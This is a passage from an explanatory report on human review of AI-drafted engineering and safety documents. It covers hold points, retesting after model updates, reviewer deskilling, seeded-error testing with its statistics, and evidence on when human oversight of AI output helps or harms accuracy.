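The stress results were harder to accept. The calculated stress in the spar's flange, which carries much of the bending, was 246.5 MPa, about half the yield limit of 469 MPa. But a coarser mesh had given 182.6 MPa. The difference was 25.9% of the finer mesh's result, and Tan's rule allowed 5%. A stiffener also failed the rule, with a change of 16.4%. The software returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria, so engineers had to judge whether the results were acceptable.

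Tan expected an unreliable stress peak where the spar was clamped, so his rule excluded that region. He had not foreseen that the highest remaining stress would be at the other end, where the load was applied. He later found that the stress in the middle of the flange barely changed between the two meshes (179.4 and 179.7 MPa). Excluding both ends afterwards would have made the flange result look converged, although the stiffener would still have failed the rule. He left the verdict unchanged because a new exclusion would have required a new version of the rule and a new run.

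The same software did mark the buckling criteria as passed. The lowest calculated safety factor was about 4.8, against a required 1.5, and it changed by only about 0.1% between meshes. The rules could therefore distinguish a favourable result with enough evidence from one without it.

This is a single preprint about one component, and Tan, its author, set the criteria, approved the AI drafts and made the engineering judgements himself. The study cannot show whether a project team with a deadline would have left "not converged" in the record. Tan did not compare the process with manual work, so it is unclear whether the saving in design time would outweigh the effort of preparing 17 records and a tested checker.

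### One document revision from start to finish

Most safety-critical organisations already have a process for engineering changes, with named approvers, and it is usually the best place to put AI checks. *AI Reg Lab* (2026), from Great Britain's energy regulator Ofgem, supports this approach. Ofgem invited companies to test their AI uses against its guidance and discuss them with an independent panel. The participants favoured adding AI to established engineering, risk and investment processes rather than replacing them. They also thought governance should cover how people review, challenge, approve and document an AI recommendation, as well as how the model performs.

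They also found that people should remain accountable, major decisions need more scrutiny, AI can amplify poor data, and staff need the skill and confidence to question the AI. They would not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody could explain or challenge it.

The participants discussed investment decisions, not safety documents. Ofgem stresses that the findings are the participants' views and not its own policy. These views are informed, but they include no measurements of how well the approach works.

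An invented example shows how the checks fit into a change process. A plant is replacing a cooling-water pump. The new motor draws 250 kW instead of 200 kW, so an engineer has to revise the part of the safety analysis that covers the emergency diesel generator. The AI tool finds a list that gives the generator's total load as 1,780 kW, adds 50 kW, and drafts a new total of 1,830 kW, which is below the limit of 1,900 kW.

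The list is out of date. Last year the plant approved new ventilation fans that draw another 120 kW, so the true total is 1,950 kW and the generator would be overloaded. The arithmetic in the draft is correct, and the citation leads to a real plant document.

The table sets out a procedure for this revision, which combines ordinary document control with ideas from Tan and Adelard. The times are rough guesses.

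| Step | In this revision | Cost | Main error it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tool and data | The engineer uses the company's tool, which shows the revision date of every document | Licence, security review and staff to keep the library current | Leaked plant data, superseded documents |
| Labelled AI content | AI-written paragraphs carry a label through to approval | Seconds per paragraph, and a more cluttered page | A reviewer mistakes generated text for a colleague's considered work |
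| Source links | Every figure has a document, revision and page number | About an hour | Made-up or untraceable figures |
| First hold point | The engineer who looks after the generator releases the inputs before anyone calculates with them | Up to a day's wait | A wrong input that spreads to other documents |
| Independent review | A second engineer makes a load list from the register of approved changes before reading the draft | Half a day of a qualified engineer's time | Missing loads and unstated assumptions |
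| Final hold point | The responsible engineer releases or rejects the revision | Delay, especially after a rejection | Issue of a document with open questions |
| Record of checks | Each reviewer notes what they compared, and what they did not check | Ten minutes each | A belief that someone else checked |
| Retest after a model update | The tool's owner runs the test cases before engineers use the new version | Days of work for each update | New errors in a familiar tool |

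The independent review is the step most likely to find the missing fans. A source link would lead the reviewer to the same outdated list, and a label would only show that AI wrote the paragraph. The generator engineer might remember the fans at the first hold point, but the procedure should not depend on that. The second engineer finds them by checking the register of approved changes, which includes the fan project. If that engineer started from the draft's citations instead, half a day of review would still miss the error.

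A nuclear plant would need an independent check and a named approver for this revision even if a person had written it. Using AI adds mainly the tool, the labels, the links and the retests. A fair estimate of the time saved should subtract the time spent on these additions, but not the time spent on the review.

### Labels, hold points and records that work

Otten and colleagues warn that when nobody can tell human text from machine text, authorship and accountability become harder to track. A useful label should therefore show what has been checked and by whom, as well as that the text is AI-generated. It could begin as "AI draft, not verified" and change to "AI draft, total load checked against the change register by J. Patel". The label should remain in the record after approval, because another engineer may later want to copy the paragraph into a different document.

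A document system can enforce some rules better than a written procedure can. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a hazard-analysis tool with 29 governing principles, 21 for the analysis it writes and eight for the software and people around it. Its developers tied each principle to a specific point in the code that enforces it. A plant's document system could likewise block any revision that contains a figure without a source. But such a simple check can confirm only that a link exists. An engineer in a hurry could attach any document to get past it, so someone still has to open the link and check that the source supports the figure.

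The final hold point should also block every other route to approval. If the responsible engineer rejects the generator calculation, the system should show that rejection to anyone else who is asked to approve it. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) says that people should challenge an AI system when they feel they need to, even if an investigation then finds no fault. If managers complain about every unnecessary stop, staff will soon become less willing to stop work when they should.

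An entry in the record of checks should state what the reviewer did and did not check. For example, "Compared the load list with the change register up to 3 October. Recalculated the total. Did not check the motor's starting current" shows the responsible engineer what remains open, whereas "reviewed, no comments" is of little use. If someone later discovers that the register was wrong, staff can also find every document that relied on it.

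*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) proposes a similar discipline for systems engineering. A named person makes every assertion that enters the shared engineering record, and AI-assisted contributions must pass a review first. The paper argues that this could improve the evidence for certification, because engineers often reconstruct the reasons for a design long after they made the decision. Recording the reasons at the time would help. The paper's claim that existing accountability remains undisturbed is less convincing, because a named person can approve an assertion without examining it.

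Before using such a procedure, a team can look for ways in which it might fail. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) applies STPA, the hazard-analysis method described earlier, to the behaviour of LLM tools and to how people interact with them. The paper recommends validation practices and training for engineers. In the pump example, a team using STPA would ask how each release could go wrong:

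- The generator engineer releases the inputs before the latest change reaches the register.
- The reviewer approves one version of the draft, and someone issues another.
- Nobody releases the inputs, but the calculation goes ahead because the deadline has arrived.
- The responsible engineer withdraws an approval after other teams have already used the result.

Each answer leads to a specific fix. For example, the document system can address the second problem by cancelling an approval whenever anyone changes the text.

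### What has to happen when the model changes?

With ordinary software, engineers can usually work out which functions an update affects and retest those. Adelard explains that this doesn't work well for machine learning, because a change in the training data or process can alter the model's behaviour in apparently unrelated places. Engineers should expect an update to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. Test results apply only to the version tested.

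An engineering company seldom trains its own LLM, but it can control the parts of the system that affect its work. Each change to these parts calls for a different response.

| Change | What to do before relying on the tool again |
|---|---|
| New model version, standing instructions or search settings | Run the full set of test cases, as for a shared prompt, and repeat any statistical calibration |
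| New or withdrawn documents | Check that the tool finds the new revision and no longer uses the old one |
| New rule in the checking software | Test the rule on good and bad examples, then recheck products that relied on the old rule |
| New type of equipment or task | Grade the task again and add test cases for it |

The owner should compare the old and new models' results question by question. Suppose the old model got 27 of 30 test questions right and the new one gets 28. Both of the new model's errors may still be on questions that the old one answered correctly. Engineers who have learned where the old model was weak would then be checking for the wrong errors. The owner should tell them which answers have changed as well as the new score.

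Updates are especially time-consuming for units that rely on Tan's type B. If checking one output takes half an hour, checking 299 takes about 150 hours, and the organisation has to repeat that work after each material change in the model. With such a change every three months, it would spend about 600 hours a year checking a single type of task. It may do better to keep an older model for as long as the supplier supports it, or to have a person review each output.

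An update can also arrive halfway through a job. If the old model wrote the first half of a safety analysis and the new one writes the rest, the team should record which model wrote each part. The team can finish with the old version if it is still available. Otherwise, the team should use the fallback until the new version has passed its tests. The fallback works only if people keep the skills to do the work without AI.

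A change to the plant can make an AI tool less reliable even if the model stays the same. Adelard warns that AI is sensitive to differences between the data it learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a new naming system for valves could stop a document search tool from finding older reports. The plant's change process should therefore include a check on whether any AI tool depends on what is changing.

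### What if engineers use tools that nobody approved?

These checks all depend on the organisation knowing when someone has used AI. An engineer who pastes a calculation into a public chatbot at home bypasses the approved library, the label and the retest, and the reviewer receives what looks like a colleague's own work. The engineer may also disclose confidential data, as happened in the NSPE ethics case.

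Otten and colleagues observe that many organisations lack company-wide standards for prompts, model validation and data, so practice is inconsistent between departments. They also describe accidental disclosure of confidential data as a risk. They do not measure how often engineers use unapproved tools. An organisation that asks its staff about this will probably get an underestimate, because they would have to admit to breaking a rule.

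A strict procedure can make the problem worse by encouraging engineers to hide their use of AI. If an "AI draft" label adds half a day of review, an engineer with a deadline has a reason to remove it. The organisation can weaken that incentive by basing the main checks on the consequence of an error, regardless of who or what wrote the draft. For example, the generator calculation needs an independent load list whether an engineer or an AI drafted it. The reviewer can then use the label to decide which errors to look for, but the review takes place with or without it.

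Several other measures should help, although the case for them is practical reasoning and not experimental evidence:

- Provide an approved tool that is good enough and quick to get access to. People have less reason to use a public one if the company's version can search the plant's own documents.
- Publish a short list of what staff may do with public tools, such as rewording a general email, and what they must never enter, such as plant drawings or security information.
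- Let staff report past use without punishment, so that reviewers can recheck the documents it affected.
- Ask at every handover, "Which parts did AI help with?" This is easier to answer honestly than "Did you follow the AI policy?"
- Give someone the job of answering requests for new tools within days. If the answer takes six months, many engineers will not wait for it.

Blocking public AI sites on company computers can reduce casual use and accidental leaks, but an engineer can still type a question into a phone. If the tools are useful, a complete ban also means losing their benefits. Thomas and Wagner include unwarranted rejection of LLM tools among the risks they examine, along with over-reliance. An organisation that bans AI and assumes its staff comply may face both problems, because unlabelled AI text still reaches its reviewers.

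## How can reviewers be kept alert and skilled, and how can that be measured?

A hold point stops an error only if the person who releases the work has examined it properly. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people alert, mostly on members of the public doing short online tasks. An employer can use the results to decide what to try with engineers, but not to predict how many errors the engineers would then catch.

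### Does it help to answer first?

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think before they accept an answer. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

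| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing made people considerably more accurate when the AI was wrong, but people without AI did much better still on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that forcing made people about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right, presumably because they also rejected some good advice.

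That trade-off may be worthwhile in safety-critical work, because an engineer who wrongly doubts a figure may lose an hour tracing it, while one who wrongly accepts it may put a false limit into a safety analysis. The participants had no source document to check their doubts against, so they missed the right answer when they rejected good advice.

Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). The benefit also seemed larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so these designs may be least effective for the reviewers who most need help.

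In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants answered before seeing advice from GPT-4o. On difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after advice that was right half the time. If they had always known whether to trust themselves or the model, they would have reached 62.1%. Because everyone answered first, the experiment cannot measure how much that step helped, but it was clearly not enough for people to know reliably when to change their answers.

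Stein recommends that reviewers make an initial assessment without the AI's output for conclusions that matter to safety, rather than for every task. Before opening the draft, a reviewer could write down the few figures or hazards that would change the decision, with a reason for each. This might take half an hour for a calculation and half a day for a hazard analysis. After reading the draft, the reviewer should use the records to settle any differences, since coming first doesn't make either answer right.

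### Questions, warnings and displayed uncertainty

Some tools now show their planned steps, and reviewers have to judge the plan as well as the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI-assisted writing tasks and planted an error in three of the plans. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

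People who examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, without reporting a higher mental workload. But after correction for multiple comparisons, their advantage was statistically significant only over the "what if" group, not over the group with no questions. The paper's claim that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than its evidence. Asking both kinds of question also brought no clear benefit.

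Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, but the group that received them accepted the most flawed outputs. An organisation should therefore test a remedy before adopting it, even if its reviewers like it.

Bo and colleagues compared three other changes with ordinary advice:

| Change to the advice | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence telling people to verify the answer | Better decisions about when to follow advice on the logic questions, but not when estimating how many beans were in a jar | Almost none, but people may learn to ignore it |
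| Highlighting of words the model was less sure of | Less wrong advice accepted on the logic questions, but no clear gain in telling good advice from bad | People thought less well of the advice |
| Reasoning without the final answer | Less wrong advice accepted in both tasks, but sometimes less good advice too | Significantly more time |

The simple warning did surprisingly well, but each person answered only four questions, and an engineer who has seen the same warning under 400 drafts will probably stop reading it. Bo and colleagues also found that people sometimes became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a check worked.

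### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested AI explanations on three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. They were right 82% of the time alone, and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, people were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different.

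The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations mainly made the answer more persuasive. Those written by a human expert did no better on the beer reviews.

Participants found out after each beer review whether they had been right, so they could learn when to trust the AI. An engineer may wait years for that feedback or never get it.

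In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. The study suggests that software could find and highlight such inconsistencies. This would help reviewers catch a draft that gives two values for the same pressure, but not one that repeats a wrong value throughout.

### Practising with a tool that fails

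People easily agree with a warning that a tool can fail, then forget it. The physicians in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Letting people experience failures during training is more promising.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people operating a simulated process-control system. Exposing participants to rare failures of the aid during training made them check its advice more thoroughly later, but did not eliminate complacency. The sample was small, but the task is closer to plant engineering than judging beer reviews is. Similarly, Stein concludes from research on aviation training that deliberate failures work better than warnings alone but do not remove the bias.

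A half-day exercise for engineers could use the organisation's own AI tool and mistakes from its own files. Participants would review a few drafts as usual, then see what they had missed. The mistakes should include a missing record and a wrong assumption as well as a false number. Some drafts should be sound, or people may learn to reject everything.

### Which of Stein's five controls have experimental support?

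Stein proposes five controls for AI-assisted safety review. The cited evidence partly supports some of them, but nobody has tested the whole set on nuclear reviewers.

| Control | What the organisation does | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Structured independent verification | A qualified reviewer makes an initial assessment of safety-significant matters before seeing the AI output | Some. Forcing designs reduced over-reliance among the public, but answering first did not stand out |
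| Uncertainty and limits | The tool shows its confidence, assumptions and known limits prominently | Mixed. People may reject good advice along with bad |
| Traceability | Every finding links to its source and requirement | Mixed. Physicians relied on sources that seemed to support wrong advice |
| Manual review exercises | Staff do selected reviews without AI | No direct trial. Evidence that skills decline is a reason to try it |
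| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgement, and the organisation measures how well people check | Mixed for accountability, which helped students but made no significant difference to pilots. None for the monitoring Stein proposes |

Traceability is still worth keeping despite its weak experimental support, because without it a reviewer may be unable to check a figure at all. But an organisation should not assume that a link, a confidence score and a signature guarantee that a reviewer is alert.

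### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The strongest warning comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths.

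Before the tool arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Rogelberg (2025) reported that Romańczyk said the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was partly responsible.

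The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over time. The patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warns against blaming AI alone.

According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. However, a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to look worse in the next three even if nothing has changed, so chance could explain some of the difference.

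The doctors also kept practising without AI. The Hospitalist reports that, once the tool arrived, the centres randomly assigned examinations to take place with or without it. Doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in three months, an average of about 34 each, compared with about 42 before. If AI caused the decline, a simple lack of practice is therefore unlikely to explain it. The doctors may have changed how they looked at the screen, or paid less attention when the tool was off. Prospective trials, such as the Norwegian *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, are better suited to separating these explanations.

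People may also never acquire a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers who asked the AI for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

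This was a small study of one short task with a quiz straight afterwards, so it cannot show whether the gap would last, or whether those without AI would use the library better at work a month later. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a junior engineer who delivers a correct calculation has learned how to do it.

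Some loss of skill is acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that slower mental arithmetic matters little when people have calculators, which are very reliable and do a narrow job. An LLM is less reliable and may weaken the broader judgement that people need to notice its errors.

### How often should engineers practise without AI?

No study has established the right interval. The Polish results suggest that three months may be long enough for a decline to appear, so checking once a year could be too late. They also suggest that practice should include a score and feedback, because regular unassisted work did not prevent the apparent decline. A reasonable starting schedule would be:

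| When | Practice without AI | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before introducing the tool | Each reviewer checks two typical documents with known errors | Sets a baseline |
| Every three months, for work with serious consequences | One complete review or calculation, with feedback the same week | Maintains skill and reveals a decline |
| Every six months, for other engineering work | One shorter task | Keeps the method familiar |
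| Once a year | The whole team works without AI for a day | Tests whether the fallback works |

Four-hour quarterly exercises would take each engineer 16 hours a year, or about 1% of their working time. An organisation can reduce that time by using real work, for example by randomly choosing one calculation in ten for engineers to do without AI. It can lengthen the interval between exercises if results stay near the baseline for a year or two, but if results fall, it should shorten the interval and look for the cause.

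Stein adds that people can work without AI only if the organisation keeps the data, traditional tools and manual procedures they need. The annual exercise may show that nobody remembers how to search the old database, or that the company has cancelled the licence for it.

### How should junior engineers start?

Junior engineers need a different schedule because they do not yet have the skill that practice is meant to preserve. They should progress when they can show competence, not after a fixed number of months.

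1. The junior does the task without generative AI until they can complete several varied examples and explain each step to a supervisor. They can use the organisation's validated software.
2. They complete the task first, then compare it with the AI's version and use the records to explain every difference.
3. They review AI drafts that contain planted errors, while a supervisor watches how they check.
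4. They use the tool on real work, with close review at first, and join the regular practice schedule.

The third stage is easy to skip because a junior may seem to be reviewing well already. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) studied journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students reported 172 interventions, about 18% of the exchanges. Of these interventions, 74.4% concerned how well the output suited the task, such as whether it was too generic, and only 16.9% concerned errors.

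Judging whether an output suits the job is a valuable engineering skill, and these students were already using it. But the journals cannot show how many errors they missed, because nobody had planted any. A supervisor who sees a junior engineer improve many drafts should still test whether that engineer can find a false figure in a draft that otherwise suits the job.

A junior engineer can also learn from the tool's explanations. Before accepting a calculation, they can ask the tool why the formula includes a term, look up the answer in the code, and explain it to a colleague without looking at the screen. This adds perhaps 20 minutes, but it is closer to how the better learners in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used AI.

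### What can everyday measures show?

Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as something people do rather than feel, so asking reviewers whether they trust the tool will not measure it. A questionnaire can still be useful. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item scale over six studies with 1,341 people. Those with higher scores used more checking methods and judged a chatbot's claims more accurately.

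An employer could give such a scale anonymously to see where a team needs training. If the scores affect promotion, people will quickly learn which answers to give.

Stein recommends tracking how often reviewers accept or change AI output, how often they record a disagreement, and how deeply they check. Document systems can also record reading time and which sources people open. Any of these measures can reveal a problem, but good figures may be misleading.

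| Measure | Possible warning | Why a good figure may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | It rises although the tool has not changed | Rejections may fall on the wrong drafts |
| Correction rate | Reviewers correct only spelling and layout | Trivial corrections raise the count |
| Disagreement rate | Nobody has disagreed for six months | People may invent minor objections to meet a target |
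| Time spent | Someone approves 208 pages in 20 minutes, under six seconds a page | The document may be open while the reviewer does something else |
| Sources opened | The reviewer opens none | Opening a source is not the same as reading it |

A high acceptance rate proves nothing by itself. Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 drafts and accept 95.

| Reviewer | Flawed drafts received | Drafts rejected | Flawed drafts accepted |
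|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5, all flawed | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5, all sound | 5 |
| C | 15 | 5, all flawed | 10 |

Three reviewers can all accept 95% of drafts even if one makes no mistakes, another catches none of the flawed drafts and the third misses two-thirds of them. To tell the reviewers apart, the organisation needs to know which drafts were flawed. It often finds this out too late with real work, but it can plant some errors itself.

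### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security already does this with threat image projection. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns whether they spotted the fictional item, and the software records the result.

An engineering team can plant errors in AI drafts in the same way. Stein recommends blind tests, in which reviewers do not know which drafts contain planted errors, but gives no results. Reviewers should know that the programme exists, and the errors should resemble the tool's real ones. Changing "5,500" to "10,500" is a useful test, but adding a spelling mistake is not. To test whether reviewers notice omissions, the team can delete a relevant inspection report from a summary or a hazard from a list.

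The main danger is that a planted error could reach the plant. A safe procedure would work like this:

1. A small test team locks the clean draft and makes a separate copy.
2. The team plants one or two errors in the copy and records their location and the correct text.
3. The document system shows the copy only to the reviewer. It keeps the copy out of the search index, so that neither a colleague nor an AI tool can retrieve it.
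4. When the reviewer submits their comments, the system immediately reveals the planted errors and the correct text.
5. The test team transfers comments about real errors to the clean draft and deletes the copy.
6. Before the final hold point, a program confirms that the document contains none of the planted errors and differs from the locked draft only by approved changes.

If the reviewer missed a planted error, they may have missed real ones too, so someone else should review the clean draft before release. The team should not plant errors in urgent work or in any document that people might act on before the review ends. If the team cannot keep the copy with planted errors separate from the clean draft, it can use old documents, although reviewers will then probably know they are being tested.

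An airport screener may see hundreds of bags in a shift, while an engineer may review two safety documents in a week. Document review therefore offers far fewer chances to test reviewers, which limits what the results can prove.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

The 3/*n* rule for sampling records applies here too. If reviewers find all 30 seeded errors, they could still be missing about one error in ten, at 95% confidence. The exact limit is the miss rate, *m*, that would give them only a 5% chance of finding all 30:

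(1 − *m*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The same method gives limits for other results:

| Seeded errors | Found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 27 | About 24% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 299 | 1.0% |

Reviewers would have to catch about 300 seeded errors in a row to show a miss rate below 1%. A team that seeds two errors in one document a week would need about three years to test that many. By then, the tool and many of the reviewers would have changed, so most organisations should not promise such a low miss rate.

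Thirty seeded errors are still enough to reveal a serious problem. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, the chance that they will find all 30 is about 1 in 44,000. Small changes are much harder to detect. A fall from 27 errors found to 24 could easily be due to chance. The team would need about 200 seeded errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the share found from 90% to 80%.

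Ranking individual reviewers is unfair for the same reason. If ten equally skilled reviewers each receive three seeded errors and catch 90% of such errors on average, each has a 27% chance of missing at least one. Two or three of them will probably look worse than the rest by chance.

The calculation assumes that reviewers find or miss each error independently. This is not true of ten errors in one document, because a reviewer who skims the document may miss them all. The test team should spread the errors across documents, reviewers and busy weeks.

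A test of reviewers should also report each type of error separately. If reviewers find 19 of 20 false figures but only 3 of 10 omissions, the overall result is 22 of 30, or 73%. That average hides how much better the team is at checking numbers than at noticing missing records.

Seeded errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers find 24 of 30 seeded errors, or 80%, and also find eight real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to find, there were about 8 / 0.8 = 10, so two are probably still in the drafts. Real errors may well be harder to find, since people can only plant errors they can think of, and reviewers who know about the programme may look more carefully. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

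These tests also help to explain why reviewers make fewer corrections after a model update. If reviewers still find the same share of comparable seeded errors, better drafts are a more likely reason than weaker checking.

### Is it safe to disagree with the tool?

A reviewer may notice an error and still let it pass because objecting is too much trouble. Stein warns that formal rules for independent review will not be enough if reviewers who challenge AI findings face schedule pressure, damage to their reputation or friction with managers. He recommends that reviewers record their doubts, the alternatives they considered, and cases where their judgement differed from the AI's.

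If every recorded objection turns out to be correct, reviewers are probably keeping their weaker doubts to themselves, and some of those would have been correct too. A useful record therefore includes objections that took an hour to investigate and turned out to be wrong.

If reviewers find 90% of seeded errors in ordinary weeks but 60% just before a deadline, the first remedy should be more time or fewer drafts rather than more training. The organisation should not discipline reviewers for missing a seeded error, or they will start hunting for seeded errors and warning each other where they are. If a reviewer keeps missing errors over many tests, a supervisor can watch them work, find out why, and restrict what they approve until they improve.

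A senior manager can learn a lot by tracing what happened to the last ten AI drafts that reviewers rejected. For each one, the manager should ask who had to explain the delay, whether anyone thanked the reviewer, and whether a colleague approved the same draft unchanged the next day.

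## When is human review the wrong safeguard?

Human review is the wrong safeguard when reviewers cannot do what an organisation asks of them, even if it trains them, tests them with planted errors and thanks them for objecting. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that governments routinely require oversight that people cannot provide.

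### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The policies rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and most of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't do so reliably. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but this typically made their decisions worse.

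Green's second objection is that a promise of human review can make a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. The promise also shifts blame from the people who chose the tool to the people who operate it, as Elish warned. The public can then be worse off even if the reviewer works hard, because without that promise the agency might have rejected the tool. Green argues that if an organisation trusts a tool so little that people must keep overriding it, the organisation should improve the tool or, if it can't, stop using it.

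The same thing could happen at an engineering company. Suppose a drafting tool gets one figure in ten wrong and would fail a test on its own, but managers approve buying it because an engineer will read and sign off on every draft.

Green also points out that reviewing can be harder than the original task. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. This argument is strongest for predictions, since a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will offend again, but an engineer who doubts a containment leak rate can open the design document. Green's evidence therefore applies poorly to a figure with a source and better to a diagnosis or a hazard list, where no document contains the right answer.

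He wants to keep people involved in decisions, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of review works, and to win public approval before they use it. A plant could similarly require a project team to show how many deliberately inserted errors its reviewers find in this kind of document, and to get an independent safety committee's agreement, before anyone counts the review as a safeguard.

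### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Both analyses express results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

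| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did better than the stronger partner by 0.46 when that was the person, but worse by 0.54 when it was the AI.

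One experiment in that analysis shows the pattern clearly because it used the same design for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human review that helps today could do harm once the AI becomes better than the reviewer at the task.

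Neither result is settled. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer result makes it less likely that the problem was disappearing. But only 54 of the newer experiments had tested AI alone, and without outliers the loss shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The researchers also checked only small samples of their AI agents' work. The experiments varied enormously, and an average score is a poor guide to the rare, serious error that matters most in a safety analysis.

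For a company deciding whether to give its engineers an AI tool, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people working alone, and the results are encouraging. A company that relies on an engineer to make AI output safe needs to compare the AI's output with and without the engineer's review. The negative figures suggest that this review may not make the output safer.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but the finding fits the bird and hotel results. An engineer may add more by choosing the operating conditions for a calculation than by rereading all the numbers it produces.

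### When does review reduce errors?

A reviewer can introduce an error by changing something that was right. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

error rate without review = *e*

error rate with review = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

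The second is smaller than the first only if:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a tool gets 1% of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 50 of these but spoils 99 of the 9,900 correct ones, so review raises the number of errors from 100 to 149.

That count treats all errors alike. If a missed error costs *M* and a wrong correction costs *W*, review pays when:

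*M* / *W* > (1 − *e*) × *f* / (*e* × *d*) = 99 / 50 ≈ 2

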